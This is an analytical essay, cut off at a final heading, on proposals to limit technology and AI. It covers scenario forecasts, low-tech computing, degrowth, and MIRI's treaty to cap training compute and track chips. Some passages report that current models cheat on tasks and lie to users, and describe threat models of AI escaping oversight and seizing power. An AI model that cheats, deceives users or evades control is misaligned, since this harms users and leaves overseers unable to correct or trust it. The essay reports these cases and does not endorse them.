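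Barkett's case is convincing for Altman, who reduces decades of investment and disputed technical choices to the words "deep learning worked", as if nobody had decided anything. It is weaker for Amodei, because the passage Barkett relies on most is about politics. In it, Amodei suggests that humanity was already heading towards democracy and the rule of law, that AI could get it there sooner, and that this holds "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". Someone can believe all of that and still think governments could slow AI down.

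An omission is also weaker evidence when the subject of the text explains it. Amodei opened his essay on AI's benefits by explaining why he and Anthropic had so far talked mostly about risks. If an essay on that subject leaves out limits, that doesn't show that he opposes them.

Barkett acknowledges that two essays can't show how readers responded, and that imitation or shared commercial pressure may explain part of the resemblance. Still, the paper suggests that these companies' position pushes their leaders towards this kind of vision, whatever their personal views. Amodei's later career fits poorly with a strong version of that claim, because he still runs Anthropic and by 2026 was publicly arguing for a slower pace. Barkett could fairly reply that a plan for pacing still leaves the companies in charge of the technology, but that is a different criticism from saying that other speeds never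 come up.

### Manifestos that ask for limits

Advocates outside government and the big laboratories do name limits, which makes the broadest claim in this literature hard to accept. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that programmatic texts from three groups all treat AI's course as largely fixed and so narrow the range of policies that seem possible. They compared one text from each group: *The Problem* (2025) by MIRI, the institute that wants a halt; *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants faster development; and the research philosophy (2022) of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies the harm AI does now. They examined what future each text promotes, whom it presents as winners and losers, what role it gives to science, and how much room it leaves for human choice.

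Two of the three groups, MIRI and DAIR, suggest in their own summaries that AI's course can still be changed. MIRI calls for an off switch, and DAIR calls for the freedom to refuse harmful systems.

The disagreement comes from the word "deterministic". Oldenburg and Papyshev apply it to MIRI because MIRI predicts catastrophe unless governments step in, and to DAIR because DAIR predicts worsening inequality unless communities resist. Both predictions are conditional. MIRI and DAIR may be wrong about the danger, but they clearly believe people can change the outcome. Andreessen comes closer to determinism in the ordinary sense, since he treats technology and free markets as the only way to prosperity and nearly every restraint as an obstacle.

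A narrower version of the claim is more plausible, namely that people can end up considering fewer remedies even while they are actively debating limits. Each group presents its own remedy as the only one that would work, so a reader persuaded by MIRI might lose interest in smaller measures such as audits or liability rules.

The alternative that Oldenburg and Papyshev recommend also narrows the options. They want governments to learn from observed effects, run pilot schemes and revise their rules as evidence comes in. A government following this approach would rarely limit a technology before it had done visible damage, which suits harms that are small and repeated. They offer nuclear safety as a model, because American regulators tightened their rules after accidents, but they acknowledge that people who fear superintelligence expect no second chance, and they leave that dispute open.

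Oldenburg and Papyshev also survey policy in the European Union, Britain, the United States, Brazil, Russia and China. They find risk categories, reporting thresholds and industrial plans, but no government considering a ceiling on how capable AI may become. They say it is unclear whether ideas like MIRI's or Andreessen's reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or another channel, and suggest that future researchers ask the people involved.

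### Slow futures that nobody chose

Official forecasters have more freedom than a ministry defending its programme because they can describe a future without endorsing it. One example is *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) combined expert interviews, a research review, foresight exercises and extrapolated trends, using information up to October 2025. They developed four scenarios, all of which they consider plausible, and gave no probabilities.

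| Scenario | What produces it | AI systems in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Present methods reach fundamental limits and no major innovation replaces them | Quickly do many tasks that take people hours, unreliably and with much help |
| Progress slows | Present methods mature and the easy gains run out | Handle well-defined tasks of hours or days and leave important decisions to people |
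| Progress continues | Rapid advances go on | Do many digital professional tasks that might take a person a month |
| Progress accelerates | Advances become dramatic | Match or surpass people at cognitive work |

In both of the slower futures, progress stalls because researchers run out of ways to advance, not because anyone decides to stop. The eight variants that Hobbs and colleagues add also differ in what the systems can do, from a "narrow tool" up to superintelligence. The discussion of background factors briefly covers regulation and public opinion, with the remark that their effect could go in either direction.

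The same paper contains most of the material for a scenario in which governments choose to slow AI development. Hobbs and colleagues cite estimates that by 2030 developers could carry out training runs with 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, and that a lack of electric power would begin to hold back further growth at around that time. They also point out that governments will decide how much energy and water AI developers get, and they mention a data-centre project in Chile that paused until its backers had dealt with concerns about water. A government that refused developers the power in 2028 would bring the slowdown forward by two years through policy, but the paper includes no scenario in which a government does this.

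Foresight teams have a respectable reason for leaving deliberate limits out. Officials use scenarios like these to test their plans against events outside their control, and a government's own decisions aren't such events. But this reason is weaker for the OECD, many of whose members are small. If the United States and China agreed to cap frontier AI, the cap would be as far outside Slovenia's control as a technical plateau, and Slovenia would need to plan for it just as much. The Centre for Future Generations included a binding treaty in its scenarios, so the method doesn't rule out such limits.

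The OECD's paper on four futures contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment that Bengio chairs, according to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. That report likewise considers it plausible that progress will slow or level off, continue, or speed up by 2030, and it gives shortages of data and energy as examples of obstacles. In July 2026, the British Government Office for Science published a similar range in *AI Scenarios 2030*, which it wants to serve as a shared baseline for thinking across government. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) describes five futures that run from slowing progress, with less disruption than expected, to a take-off.

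ADEME, the French state agency for ecological transition, modelled restraint as a choice in *Transition(s) 2050*, a 2021 report that describes four ways for France to reach carbon neutrality by mid-century. In the most restrained scenario, "Frugal Generation", people travel less, eat much less meat, and repair and reuse what they have. The other three rely respectively on regional cooperation, green technology, and a gamble that engineers can repair the damage afterwards.

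ADEME assumes that data centres use about as much energy in 2050 as in 2020 under its two more restrained scenarios, including the frugal one, because the flow of data stops growing. They use ten times as much under the green-technology scenario and fifteen times as much, or growth of a little over 9% a year, under the repair scenario, where AI and connected devices are everywhere. ADEME made these assumptions before the boom that followed ChatGPT, so a French government that adopted the frugal path now would have to reverse some growth as well as prevent more.

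ADEME's scenarios include deliberate limits because the agency started from a target, carbon neutrality, and worked out which societies could meet it. Using less was an obvious candidate. The OECD asked how far AI might advance by 2030, and that question tends to lead people to look for what drives or hinders AI progress. An agency that started from a target such as keeping every AI system within what its operators can reliably control would quickly find limits among its scenarios.

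### After the hearings of 2023 and 2024

Leach and Barkett both published in 2026, but the texts they read date from 2023 and 2024. By late 2026, AI company employees had publicly proposed limits, voters in some places had imposed them on data centres, and members of Congress were no longer dealing only with a letter from a nonprofit. A claim that American politics leaves no room for the subject would be out of date.

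The ballot measures also came through local votes on land, power and water, which none of these studies covered. The studies had examined national strategies, a Senate subcommittee, company heads and manifestos. A study of county planning meetings in 2023 might have been a better guide to the bans than 15 hours of Senate testimony. Many of the people who voted for the bans were thinking about their own town, so the bans weren't a verdict on superintelligence.

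The argument based on national rivalry has changed the least. President Trump's case against slowing down is consistent with the strategy papers of his first term. Blumenthal's prediction about a pause has also held up in one respect, because Amodei's proposal, the best known from inside the industry, calls for pacing rather than a halt.

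## Low-technology computing and the refusal to build

People were arguing for limits on technology long before anyone proposed a ceiling on AI, and most of their reasons would still hold if AI were perfectly safe. Many of these people draw on Ivan Illich, a Catholic priest and social critic who withdrew from Church service after the Vatican banned the institute he directed in Mexico. Cayley writes in *Ivan Illich* that Illich then travelled the world telling audiences they had a last chance to rein in technologies and institutions that had outgrown their purpose.

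### Illich's two thresholds

Illich (1973), in *Tools for Conviviality*, argued that a tool can pass two thresholds, which he called watersheds. He counted institutions such as schools and hospitals as tools, along with machines. At the first threshold, the tool starts to do its job well. According to *Tools for Conviviality* (2022), a later essay on the book, Illich dated this threshold in medicine to about 1913, when a patient first had a better than even chance of getting effective treatment from a doctor. Beyond the second threshold, more of the tool leaves its users worse off. Illich described this as the point where a tool begins to "paralyze autonomous action" (quoted in the online magazine Ill Will). *Imagination lost* (2022) gives the example of cars, which people buy to get around and then sit in for hours in city traffic.

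*Computing, Complexity and Degrowth* (Girard, Rio and Couillet, 2025) quotes Illich on "radical monopoly", in which a whole kind of product gains "exclusive control over the satisfaction of a pressing need". Unlike an ordinary monopoly, which stops people from choosing another brand, a radical monopoly removes the alternatives to the product itself. For example, once shops and workplaces have spread out to suit cars, a driver stuck in traffic usually can't walk to work instead.

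Girard and colleagues call computing a "hyper-radical monopoly", because in Western societies a person without digital tools can hardly deal with the state or keep up a social life. A bank's app, for example, is a convenience until the local branch closes. After that, customers need a data plan and a phone, which they must replace every few years, to access their money.

Illich therefore defended limits in the name of freedom. He called the alternative conviviality, which he defined as "individual freedom realized in personal interdependence". *Imagination lost* reports his view that two-thirds of humanity could still avoid the industrial age by going straight to a balanced, postindustrial way of producing things.

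The second threshold is much harder to locate than the first. A historian can try to estimate a patient's odds in 1913, but people disagree about when a technology has begun to do them more harm than good. A driver stuck in traffic, for example, may still prefer driving to taking the bus. Illich used several measures. His chapter on the balance between people and tools has separate sections on biological degradation, radical monopoly, overprogramming, polarization, obsolescence and frustration, so a tool that did not pollute could still be too big.

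Not all of Illich's readers concluded that the world needs fewer computers. *A pluriverse of local worlds* (de Valk, 2021) describes Illich's great influence on Lee Felsenstein, who designed the Osborne-1, an early personal computer. Felsenstein took up the idea of tools that a community of users makes for itself, and ended up helping to start the personal computer industry.

### Three principles for a finite planet

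De Valk also traces the name of the LIMITS workshops, which computer scientists have held every year since 2015, to the limits Illich described. *Computing Within Limits*, which Bonnie Nardi and six colleagues published in 2018, gives the community three principles: question growth, consider models of scarcity, and reduce energy and material consumption.

Nardi and her colleagues acknowledge what growth has achieved, citing a rise in income per person from about $3 a day in 1800 to about $100 in the early 2000s across most of Europe and North America. But they argue that the material side of this growth cannot continue on a finite planet, and that inequality and poverty persist despite it. They favour the steady-state economy of the ecological economist Herman Daly, in which the flow of materials stays roughly constant and within ecological limits. Daly distinguished growth, a change in quantity,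 from development, a change in quality, and wanted development without growth. For a computer scientist, applying this principle means asking whether a project relies on growth, seeks it or contributes to it.

The second principle is that researchers should study scarcity before it arrives, partly by looking at places where it already exists. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti damaged the networks for water, electricity and internet access, many residents rebuilt them without central direction. They installed large private water tanks, and some wealthier households let poorer neighbours run extension cords from their supply for free. A computer scientist might learn from such a case how to design for a patchy network with no central operator.

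Under the third principle, LIMITS research should eventually save more energy and material than it consumes. Nardi and her colleagues admit that this is difficult to assess, and they accept spending resources now to prepare for a future with fewer of them. They disagree here with Green IT, the established effort to make computing cleaner, which they see as based on the assumption that engineers can work around the planet's limits.

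### When efficiency raises consumption

They doubt efficiency mainly because of the rebound effect, in which greater efficiency makes something cheaper and people then use more of it. When the extra use cancels the whole saving, people often call it the Jevons paradox. In an invented example, a service performs 100 tasks a day at 10 watt-hours each, and engineers then halve the energy per task.

| Situation | Energy per task | Tasks per day | Total energy per day |
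|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 10 Wh | 100 | 1,000 Wh |
| After it, with the same use | 5 Wh | 100 | 500 Wh |
| After it, with three times the use | 5 Wh | 300 | 1,500 Wh |
| After it, with the total capped at 1,000 Wh | 5 Wh | 200 | 1,000 Wh |

If each task takes half as much energy but use triples, total energy use rises by half. The total stays the same if use only doubles. With a cap on the total, users still benefit from the engineers' work because they can run twice as many tasks for the same energy.

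The third row is a rebound only if the lower cost caused the extra use. If people would have tripled their use anyway, the old equipment would have consumed 3,000 watt-hours, and the improvement saved half of that. Anyone who blames efficiency for rising consumption therefore needs evidence of what would have happened without the improvement, and a chart of total energy use cannot provide it.

In some cases, greater efficiency fairly clearly raises consumption. *Computing Within Limits* gives the example of cryptocurrency mining, where more efficient chips end up increasing electricity use because miners compete with one another. The article also describes an opposite case, in which a virtual meeting uses a tiny fraction of the energy of a single participant's flight. The meeting saves that energy only if it replaces the flight. Nardi and her colleagues conclude that better technology has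 to come with structural measures such as taxes, fees, rationing, quotas and tradable caps. Quotas are deliberate limits in the full sense, while more efficient chips don't limit consumption on their own.

### Four ways of wanting less

Advocates of restrained computing use many terms for it. De Valk asked users of the social network Mastodon to vote for the best umbrella term. Of the 175 votes, 37% went to "small tech" and 31% to "permacomputing", and the discussion produced another 18 suggestions. Some of these terms overlap almost completely, but collapse informatics, permacomputing, digital sufficiency and degrowth are easier to tell apart because their supporters would do different things with the same object, such as an old office laptop with a failing battery.

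A researcher in collapse informatics would make sure that the laptop's software could keep running on existing hardware after deliveries of new parts stopped, even with unreliable power and network access. De Valk's examples include Collapse OS, a minimal operating system meant to let people keep programming simple chips after civilisation collapses, and disaster.radio, a solar-powered radio network that works without the internet. Disaster.radio relies on a good deal of custom hardware, which might be hard to get in a disaster.

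Proponents of permacomputing, unlike those of collapse informatics, call for restraint now. A practitioner would replace a laptop's battery and trim its software so that the machine could last another ten years. The programmer and artist Ville-Matias Heikkilä coined the term in 2020, combining computing with permaculture, a way of farming that relies largely on natural processes. He came from the demoscene, whose members compete to fit striking graphics and music into tiny programs, some no larger than 4,096 bytes. Heikkilä accepts heavy computation only where it saves resources elsewhere.

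In *Permacomputing Aesthetics*, Mansoux, Howell and colleagues, including Heikkilä, describe several works in this spirit. One is a video game for the 1985 Nintendo console, which its makers distribute on unwanted cartridges from the late 1980s. Another is the Screenless Office, which prints news and email on old laser and receipt printers and takes input from barcode scanners and simple buttons.

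Digital sufficiency means deciding how much computing is enough for a purpose and stopping there. For example, one might ask whether every employee needs a laptop. *Post-growth HCI* (Sharma, Tuli and colleagues, 2024) describes two designs that fit the idea. Members of eReuse.org contribute at least one device to a common pool and can then use the pool's other devices without buying them. The "approximate internet" of Qadir and colleagues has a maximum standard of service as well as a minimum, and trades speed against cost, energy and coverage to provide a network that is good enough. It also runs intermittently, to remind users that its resources are finite.

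Degrowth applies to a whole economy. Girard and colleagues follow Timothée Parrique in defining it as a democratically planned reduction in production and consumption that lightens the ecological footprint, with attention to justice and well-being. Its digital branch, which they call digital de-escalation, would slow, stabilise or reverse the spread of digital technology through society. A supporter looking at the laptop would ask why the office has to process more business every year. Unlike permacomputing, which one person can practise alone, degrowth requires winning a political argument.

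### A solar-powered website

*Low-tech Magazine*, which the writer Kris De Decker has published since 2007, runs one of the best-known working systems of this kind. In 2018 the designers Marie Otsuka and Roel Roscam Abbing built a second version of its website that runs on the magazine's own server, a single-board computer powered by a solar panel and a battery. Visitors can see how much charge the battery has left, and the site goes offline when there has been too little sun to keep it charged.

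The panel and battery limit how much power the site can use. Single-board computers typically draw a few watts. If the machine draws two watts, it would use 48 watt-hours a day, about what a two-kilowatt kettle uses in a minute and a half.

The designers made the pages simple to stay within a small budget. The site is static, meaning the server sends ready-made files instead of assembling each page on request. The pages use typefaces already on the reader's device. The designers also dithered the images, reducing them to patterns of dots in a few shades to make the files smaller. De Valk puts the homepage at 561 kilobytes. A games festival that copied the site's look in 2021, but added media players and scripts, had a page of 36.88 megabytes, about 66 times as large.

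*Low-tech Magazine* gives up round-the-clock availability and full-colour photographs in exchange, which hardly matters to someone reading an essay but would be unacceptable in an emergency room. The magazine also keeps a conventional server as a backup for when the solar one is down, so its example does not show whether readers would tolerate real interruptions. An artists' project called Solar Protocol avoids most interruptions by sending each visitor to whichever of its servers around the world is in sunshine, but it needs three computers where the magazine needs one.

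Both projects bought new boards, which some of their allies object to. Supporters of salvage computing would rather write software for the millions of devices that already exist, because making even a frugal new computer uses materials and eventually adds to electronic waste.

Low-technology computing has had a mixed influence. Volkswagen Canada built a lightweight site with pictures made of text characters to sell electric cars, and de Valk calls this greenwashing.

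### What ten years of LIMITS papers contain

*Overview over the first decade of LIMITS* (Nylund, Husom and Prillard, 2026) gives a broader view of the field than a few appealing projects can. It covers 160 of the 162 papers from the workshops of 2015 to 2025, leaving out two whose full text could not be found. The researchers counted characteristic words with scripts and did not use language models for the analysis, because the results would be hard to reproduce. They also divided the papers among themselves and read them, recording whether each one mainly argued a position, reported observations or offered a solution, and whether the work had produced an artefact such as software, hardware or a framework.

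The three types were almost equally common: 56 papers argued a position (35%), 54 reported observations (34%) and 50 offered solutions (31%). Solutions have become more frequent in the last two years, but relatively few authors produced artefacts at any point in the decade. Many of these artefacts were concepts, guidelines or protocols, and software was the largest of the more tangible groups. Nylund and colleagues suggest that researchers in the field talk about reducing material use more than they build things to achieve it. They explain that researchers who want less technology may see little point in making new tools.

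Criticism of growth has become far more common. Terms such as "degrowth" and "post-growth" appeared in none of the 2019 papers and 7% of the 2020 papers, compared with 50% in 2024 and 57% in 2025. The early figures need care because an average year had only about 15 papers, so 7% may well be a single paper. The organisers' call for 2020 also asked for descriptions of future systems and discouraged purely critical work. Neither the small number of papers nor the 2020 call explains why a majority used such terms in 2025.

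About 60% of the papers mention efficiency, but only about 20% also mention the rebound effect or the Jevons paradox. About two-thirds of the papers that mention efficiency therefore leave out rebound, which the community regards as a central reason for its existence. The gap has narrowed recently. Word counts can mislead here too, as Nylund and colleagues admit, because one passing mention of a term counts as much as a whole paper on it. Someone who writes about an efficient search algorithm may also have no reason to discuss rebound.

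### From economic growth to superintelligence

The ecological case and the fear of superintelligence usually come from different people, but *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018) combines them in a thought experiment. In it, engineers have learned how to give an AI the goals they intend, and superintelligence then emerges in an economy where governments leave nearly everything to markets. Pueyo, who works on ecology, thinks the outcome could still be disastrous.

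His argument starts from a kind of natural selection among firms. Firms expand largely by reinvesting their earnings, so those that keep more tend to outgrow the rest, whatever their managers want. If two companies of equal size each earn 10% a year on their capital, and one pays half of this to its owners while the other keeps everything, the first grows by 5% a year and the second by 10%. After 50 years the second is about ten times as large.

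Pueyo writes the retained earnings of all firms together as

*RE* = *F*(*R*, *L*, *K*) − *wL* − (*i* + *δ*)*K* − *g*

*F* is what firms produce from natural resources (*R*), labour (*L*) and capital (*K*), which includes intelligent machines. The state of the environment also affects *F*. Firms pay wages at the rate *w*, returns to owners and lenders at the rate *i*, and net taxes *g*. *δ* stands for the wearing out of capital.

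Everything that firms subtract from *F*, apart from depreciation, is income for people or their governments, and selection favours firms that pay less of it. Wages fall to the minimum that keeps people alive and working, or to nothing if machines are cheaper. Firms without owners, or owned by other firms, outcompete those that pay dividends. Governments exist mainly to serve markets and negotiate their taxes with firms. In the extreme case, firms trade mostly with one another, and the economy grows without benefiting anybody. Greater efficiency does not protect nature either, because it leads to a very large rebound effect.

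Pueyo expects the rich to suffer along with everyone else, since AI would also replace senior managers and make investors redundant. He finds some hope in this, because elites who understood the danger would have a selfish reason to support degrowth. He wants an economy that rewards firms for their contribution to society, for example through a published balance sheet of their social and environmental performance, which could include how dangerous their software is. Such changes could also slow technological development by easing the competitive pressure to innovate. They would have to come early, because society might pass a point of no return well before superintelligence exists.

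This argument depends heavily on Pueyo's assumption that almost no political or technical constraints limit selection. Real companies have paid dividends for centuries without dying out, partly because owners can dismiss managers who refuse to pay them. Pueyo would presumably answer that advanced AI takes away the owners' usefulness and eventually their control, but that is a prediction. He also argues that governments would struggle to regulate AI, citing a 2015 remark by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that nobody knew how to write rules for such a bewildering variety of software. Proposals to regulate AI through chips, which an inspector can count, have since weakened that point.

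His more modest claim about competitive pressure is more plausible. It assumes only that companies build faster than they would like because they fear falling behind, not that firms are superintelligent. Degrowth would weaken that motive if it changed what firms compete for, but it is a very indirect way to slow a few AI laboratories.

### Deciding not to design

Unlike ecological restraint, refusal doesn't depend on a system's energy use. A person can reject a system as the wrong thing to build even if it uses hardly any energy. *When the Implication Is Not to Design (Technology)*, a 2011 conference paper by Baumer and Silberman, argues that researchers who study how people use computers should value the conclusion that a system should not exist as much as ideas for new systems. It proposes three questions for designers.

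The first question is whether an equally good low-tech or non-technical approach exists. At a conference panel on food, someone suggested using temperature sensors to show gardeners where to plant tomatoes. Baumer and Silberman reply that gardeners have worked this out for centuries and that a newcomer could ask the neighbours. The sensors would need maintenance and would eventually become toxic waste.

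The second question is whether the technology would cause more trouble than the situation it is supposed to improve. When researchers designed a handheld device for taking notes in church, worshippers worried that using it would disturb the inner stillness they came for. Baumer and Silberman count this as a useful finding about where computers don't belong.

The third question is whether the system solves the actual problem or only a version of it that a computer can handle. Eighteenth-century foresters calculated the maximum timber yield a forest could sustain, but their model left out birds, fungi and rotting wood, and the result was poor soil and diseased trees. Carbon calculators have a similar weakness. They can compare the emissions of two cars, but they don't weigh those emissions against the pollution from a hybrid's battery, and they do little to prompt the user to consider a bicycle.

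Suppose a city plans a chatbot for people who claim housing benefit. Clearer forms and two more clerks might work just as well. A wrong answer could leave a family without money for rent, which may be worse than waiting on the phone. And if claimants mostly call because the rules are confusing, the chatbot will explain the rules faster without making them simpler. A designer could still decide to build it, perhaps for claimants who speak a language none of the clerks know.

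Baumer and Silberman are not against technology, and one of their closing recommendations is headed "Don't Stop Building". They also suggest studying what happens when someone removes a technology from a situation, which they call "extravention".

Their questions leave the decision with the designer, whose client can hire somebody else. The research institute DAIR, by contrast, wants the people who have to live with a system, and who are most likely to be harmed by it, to be free to refuse it. However, they need a legal right or some bargaining power to enforce a refusal.

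A society that judged systems case by case could reject every harmful or pointless one and still build more data centres each year to run the useful ones. A strict cap on the energy used for computing would not stop a government from using its share for surveillance. People who want less computing and better computing therefore need to argue for a limit on the total as well as for refusing particular systems.

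### Objections to having less

Practitioners of permacomputing have themselves bluntly raised the charge of privilege. Mansoux and colleagues, writing from Europe, acknowledge that most people, even in rich countries, cannot afford to opt out of the mainstream economy. They worry that their work will become a hobby that turns poverty into a style by copying the look of repairs that others improvise out of necessity. Their hardware also comes from the global supply chains they criticise. De Valk adds that most of the small networks depend on unpaid labour, so only people with time and money can run them.

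Mansoux and colleagues reply that privilege doesn't excuse continuing to waste resources, and that scarcity will eventually reach even the most protected regions, where experience of working within limits will be useful. De Valk wants society to value the unpaid work and to require manufacturers to make repairable devices. De Valk's reply is better because limiting a personal website is mostly an option for people with free time, while a rule that phone batteries must be replaceable does the most for people who can't afford a new phone.

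Scaling up low-technology computing is harder. Girard and colleagues attribute this to "ratchet effects", which let a technology spread but prevent its use from declining. People become attached to their devices and organise their lives around them. Networks become more valuable as they grow, so a person who leaves a messaging service loses touch with everybody on it, while each of the others loses one contact. Powerful groups also have reasons to preserve the complicated systems that keep them in charge. Sharma and colleagues point out that designers who want to help are also under pressure, because companies want products that sell and universities reward rapid publication.

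Girard and colleagues hope for simplification from the bottom up, through methods that help people disengage from digital habits and infrastructure. But the ratchets they describe defeat individual effort. Their literature search can't settle the matter, because they excluded articles that accept economic growth, which left only 15. De Valk answers that small systems can multiply and link up without any of them becoming large, though this suits websites and community networks better than it suits a tax authority.

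The taxes and quotas in *Computing Within Limits* are a more plausible way to reach national scale, because they change the situation for everyone at once. In ADEME's frugal scenario for France, the energy use of data centres stays flat, which is roughly what such a policy would have to achieve. Neither work explains how to win a majority for it, and an early LIMITS paper warned that "less" is hard to sell politically. The data-centre bans of November 2026 show that some voters will support a local limit, but rationing computing nationally would be a much larger step.

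Poorer countries might suffer if computing stopped growing before they had their share. Nardi and her colleagues, following Daly, respond that rich countries must shrink their resource use enough to leave room for necessary growth elsewhere, within a global limit. Sharma and colleagues describe a similar division, with degrowth for the Global North and "post-development" for the Global South, meaning alternatives to centralised industry that build on local production and knowledge.

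This answers the charge that LIMITS researchers want to keep the poor offline. It does not address the transition, in which a shrinking North would buy fewer minerals, devices and services from countries that depend on selling them. It is also not obvious that people in poorer countries want post-development rather than ordinary development, and the LIMITS literature offers little evidence on the question. Nylund and colleagues found only four countries from outside the rich, industrialised, democratic West among the 20 that contributed most papers, and none of the four had contributed recently.

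The least developed part of the case concerns rivals who don't limit themselves. *Computing Within Limits* discusses competition among cryptocurrency miners, and Pueyo discusses selection among firms. Pueyo goes furthest towards a remedy, proposing to reform international integration so that democracies control markets and not the reverse. But he is concerned with commercial competition and doesn't explain what a country should do about a military rival that keeps building.

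How much it matters whether others adopt the same limit depends on the limit's purpose. A town that wants a quiet river, or a customer who wants a phone that lasts ten years, benefits regardless of what others do. Some low-tech measures might even strengthen a country against its rivals, since hospitals that can run on old machines and intermittent power are less vulnerable to a blackout or a chip embargo. But a limit meant to prevent dangerous AI depends on other countries' restraint. A country that gave up its largest data centres to protect the climate would still be exposed to whatever AI its rivals trained in theirs.

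## Halting the most advanced AI by capping compute

Supporters of a halt want a worldwide limit on only the most capable AI systems, so that no rival can escape it. The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team. They argue that superintelligence may come soon, that nobody yet knows how to make it safe, and that a failure could not be undone. They conclude that development should stop until people know how to make it safe.

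### The premises and their critics

Scher and colleagues cite forecasters whose median dates for AI that can automate AI research run from 2028 to 2033. After that, they think, AI systems might produce far more capable successors within months or a few years. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who founded DAIR, and three co-authors rejected this kind of premise in March 2023. They regarded talk of powerful digital minds as a distraction from the harm companies were already doing with automated systems. The urgency would also disappear if progress stalled, as it does in one OECD scenario. But the case for a halt requires only a real chance that superintelligence comes soon, so a critic has to be fairly sure that it won't.

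Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. Scher and colleagues consider it unsolved because a model's behaviour comes from training rather than from code written line by line. Training sets hundreds of billions of weights or more, and nobody can adjust them by hand to give the model a particular goal. Current models sometimes cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts to prevent this.

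Some researchers at AI companies expect AI systems to do much of the alignment research themselves. OpenAI set up a team for this purpose but has since disbanded it, and Anthropic has made it a focus. Scher and colleagues reply that an early system may be too weak to solve the problem, while a stronger one may already be too dangerous to trust. They admit that the plan might work if companies were far more cautious than they are now.

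Other critics doubt that a failure would be final. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to give defenders better technology early, which is roughly how societies have handled other dangerous inventions. Scher and colleagues answer that some technologies favour the attacker, and that even where defence eventually wins, it may arrive too late. They cite biological weapons as one example, but think humanity would probably survive an AI-assisted biological attack. The claim that a failure could not be undone rests mainly on the danger that AI systems could become capable enough to take power from humans and keep it.

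Some people who accept much of the danger still reject stopping. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should race ahead while slowing its opponents. President Trump's position is less clear. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes him telling the United Nations in September 2026, "We will only encourage superintelligence". In the same speech he announced that American government documents would use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so he may have just meant AI.

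Scher and colleagues rely heavily on the claim that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%. They say no government would accept such a risk from a nuclear plant. The 2023 survey they cite supports the figure less strongly than this suggests. In it, 38% of the AI researchers who responded gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Even if the risk is intolerable, whether a halt would remove it depends on how long the halt would hold and what would happen when it broke down.

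### From six months to no fixed date

*Superintelligence ban*, an encyclopedia article, traces the idea to debates early this century, when philosopher Nick Bostrom and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky warned that self-improving AI could quickly escape human oversight. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute brought the demand to a wide public with an open letter calling for a six-month pause, and for a government moratorium if the laboratories didn't act quickly. Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed the letter. Yudkowsky did not, because he thought it asked for too little.

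No leading laboratory paused, and Musk founded his own AI company, xAI, the same year. That May, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but the statement included no call to stop development.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that this could be done safely and strong public support. The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. These conditions might not be met for decades, or ever, whereas the pause requested in the 2023 letter could have ended in the autumn of that year. The statement gave no details of enforcement.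 MIRI published its draft agreement in November 2025.

### Thresholds and chips

The United States and China would lead MIRI's coalition through an Executive Council that could later admit other countries. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, they would probably gain a couple of years.

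The agreement bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval, and inspectors monitor them. Smaller runs need no permission. The upper limit is low enough to rule out even some models that did not lead the field in 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and they would let the coalition change it.

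The coalition also has to know where the chips are. The draft prohibits anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at a precision commonly used for training, so 16 running at full speed would reach 10²² operations in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years. Real training runs are slower because chips spend some time waiting for data. But someone who secretly linked 50 such clusters with fast enough connections could reach the upper limit of 10²⁴ in about two weeks.

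Police and intelligence agencies would look for existing chips using sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, inspections and tips from whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues consider voluntary registration insufficient because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. New chips are easier to track because so few factories make them.

Inspectors would check whether chips in the monitored facilities were running existing models or training new ones. At first, they would have continuous physical access. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could do some of the checking, which would reduce the number of visits and allow more uses of the chips.

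### Banned research and enforcement

Because algorithmic progress would gradually weaken a cap on training, MIRI would also ban research that leads towards more capable general AI or makes the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but see no way to avoid it here. They would exempt AI for specific purposes, such as self-driving cars.

They think the research ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned work. Governments would interview these researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. The coalition could also keep a list of approved training methods. If an inspector found an unfamiliar method in a permitted run, that would be evidence of forbidden research.

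Regulators would find it hard to separate permitted work from forbidden work. For example, a hospital's engineers might discover how to train an X-ray-reading program with a tenth of the usual data. Their purpose would be narrow and useful, but the same method might work for a general model. Allowing such discoveries would weaken the cap on training, but banning them would hold back medicine.

The coalition would first restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that refuse to join. It could add diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions if it found someone working towards superintelligence. If those failed, members could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the project. The phrase leaves room for sabotage or military force, and Scher and colleagues compare such disruption to past interventions against violators of arms-control agreements.

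### Staging, ending and costs

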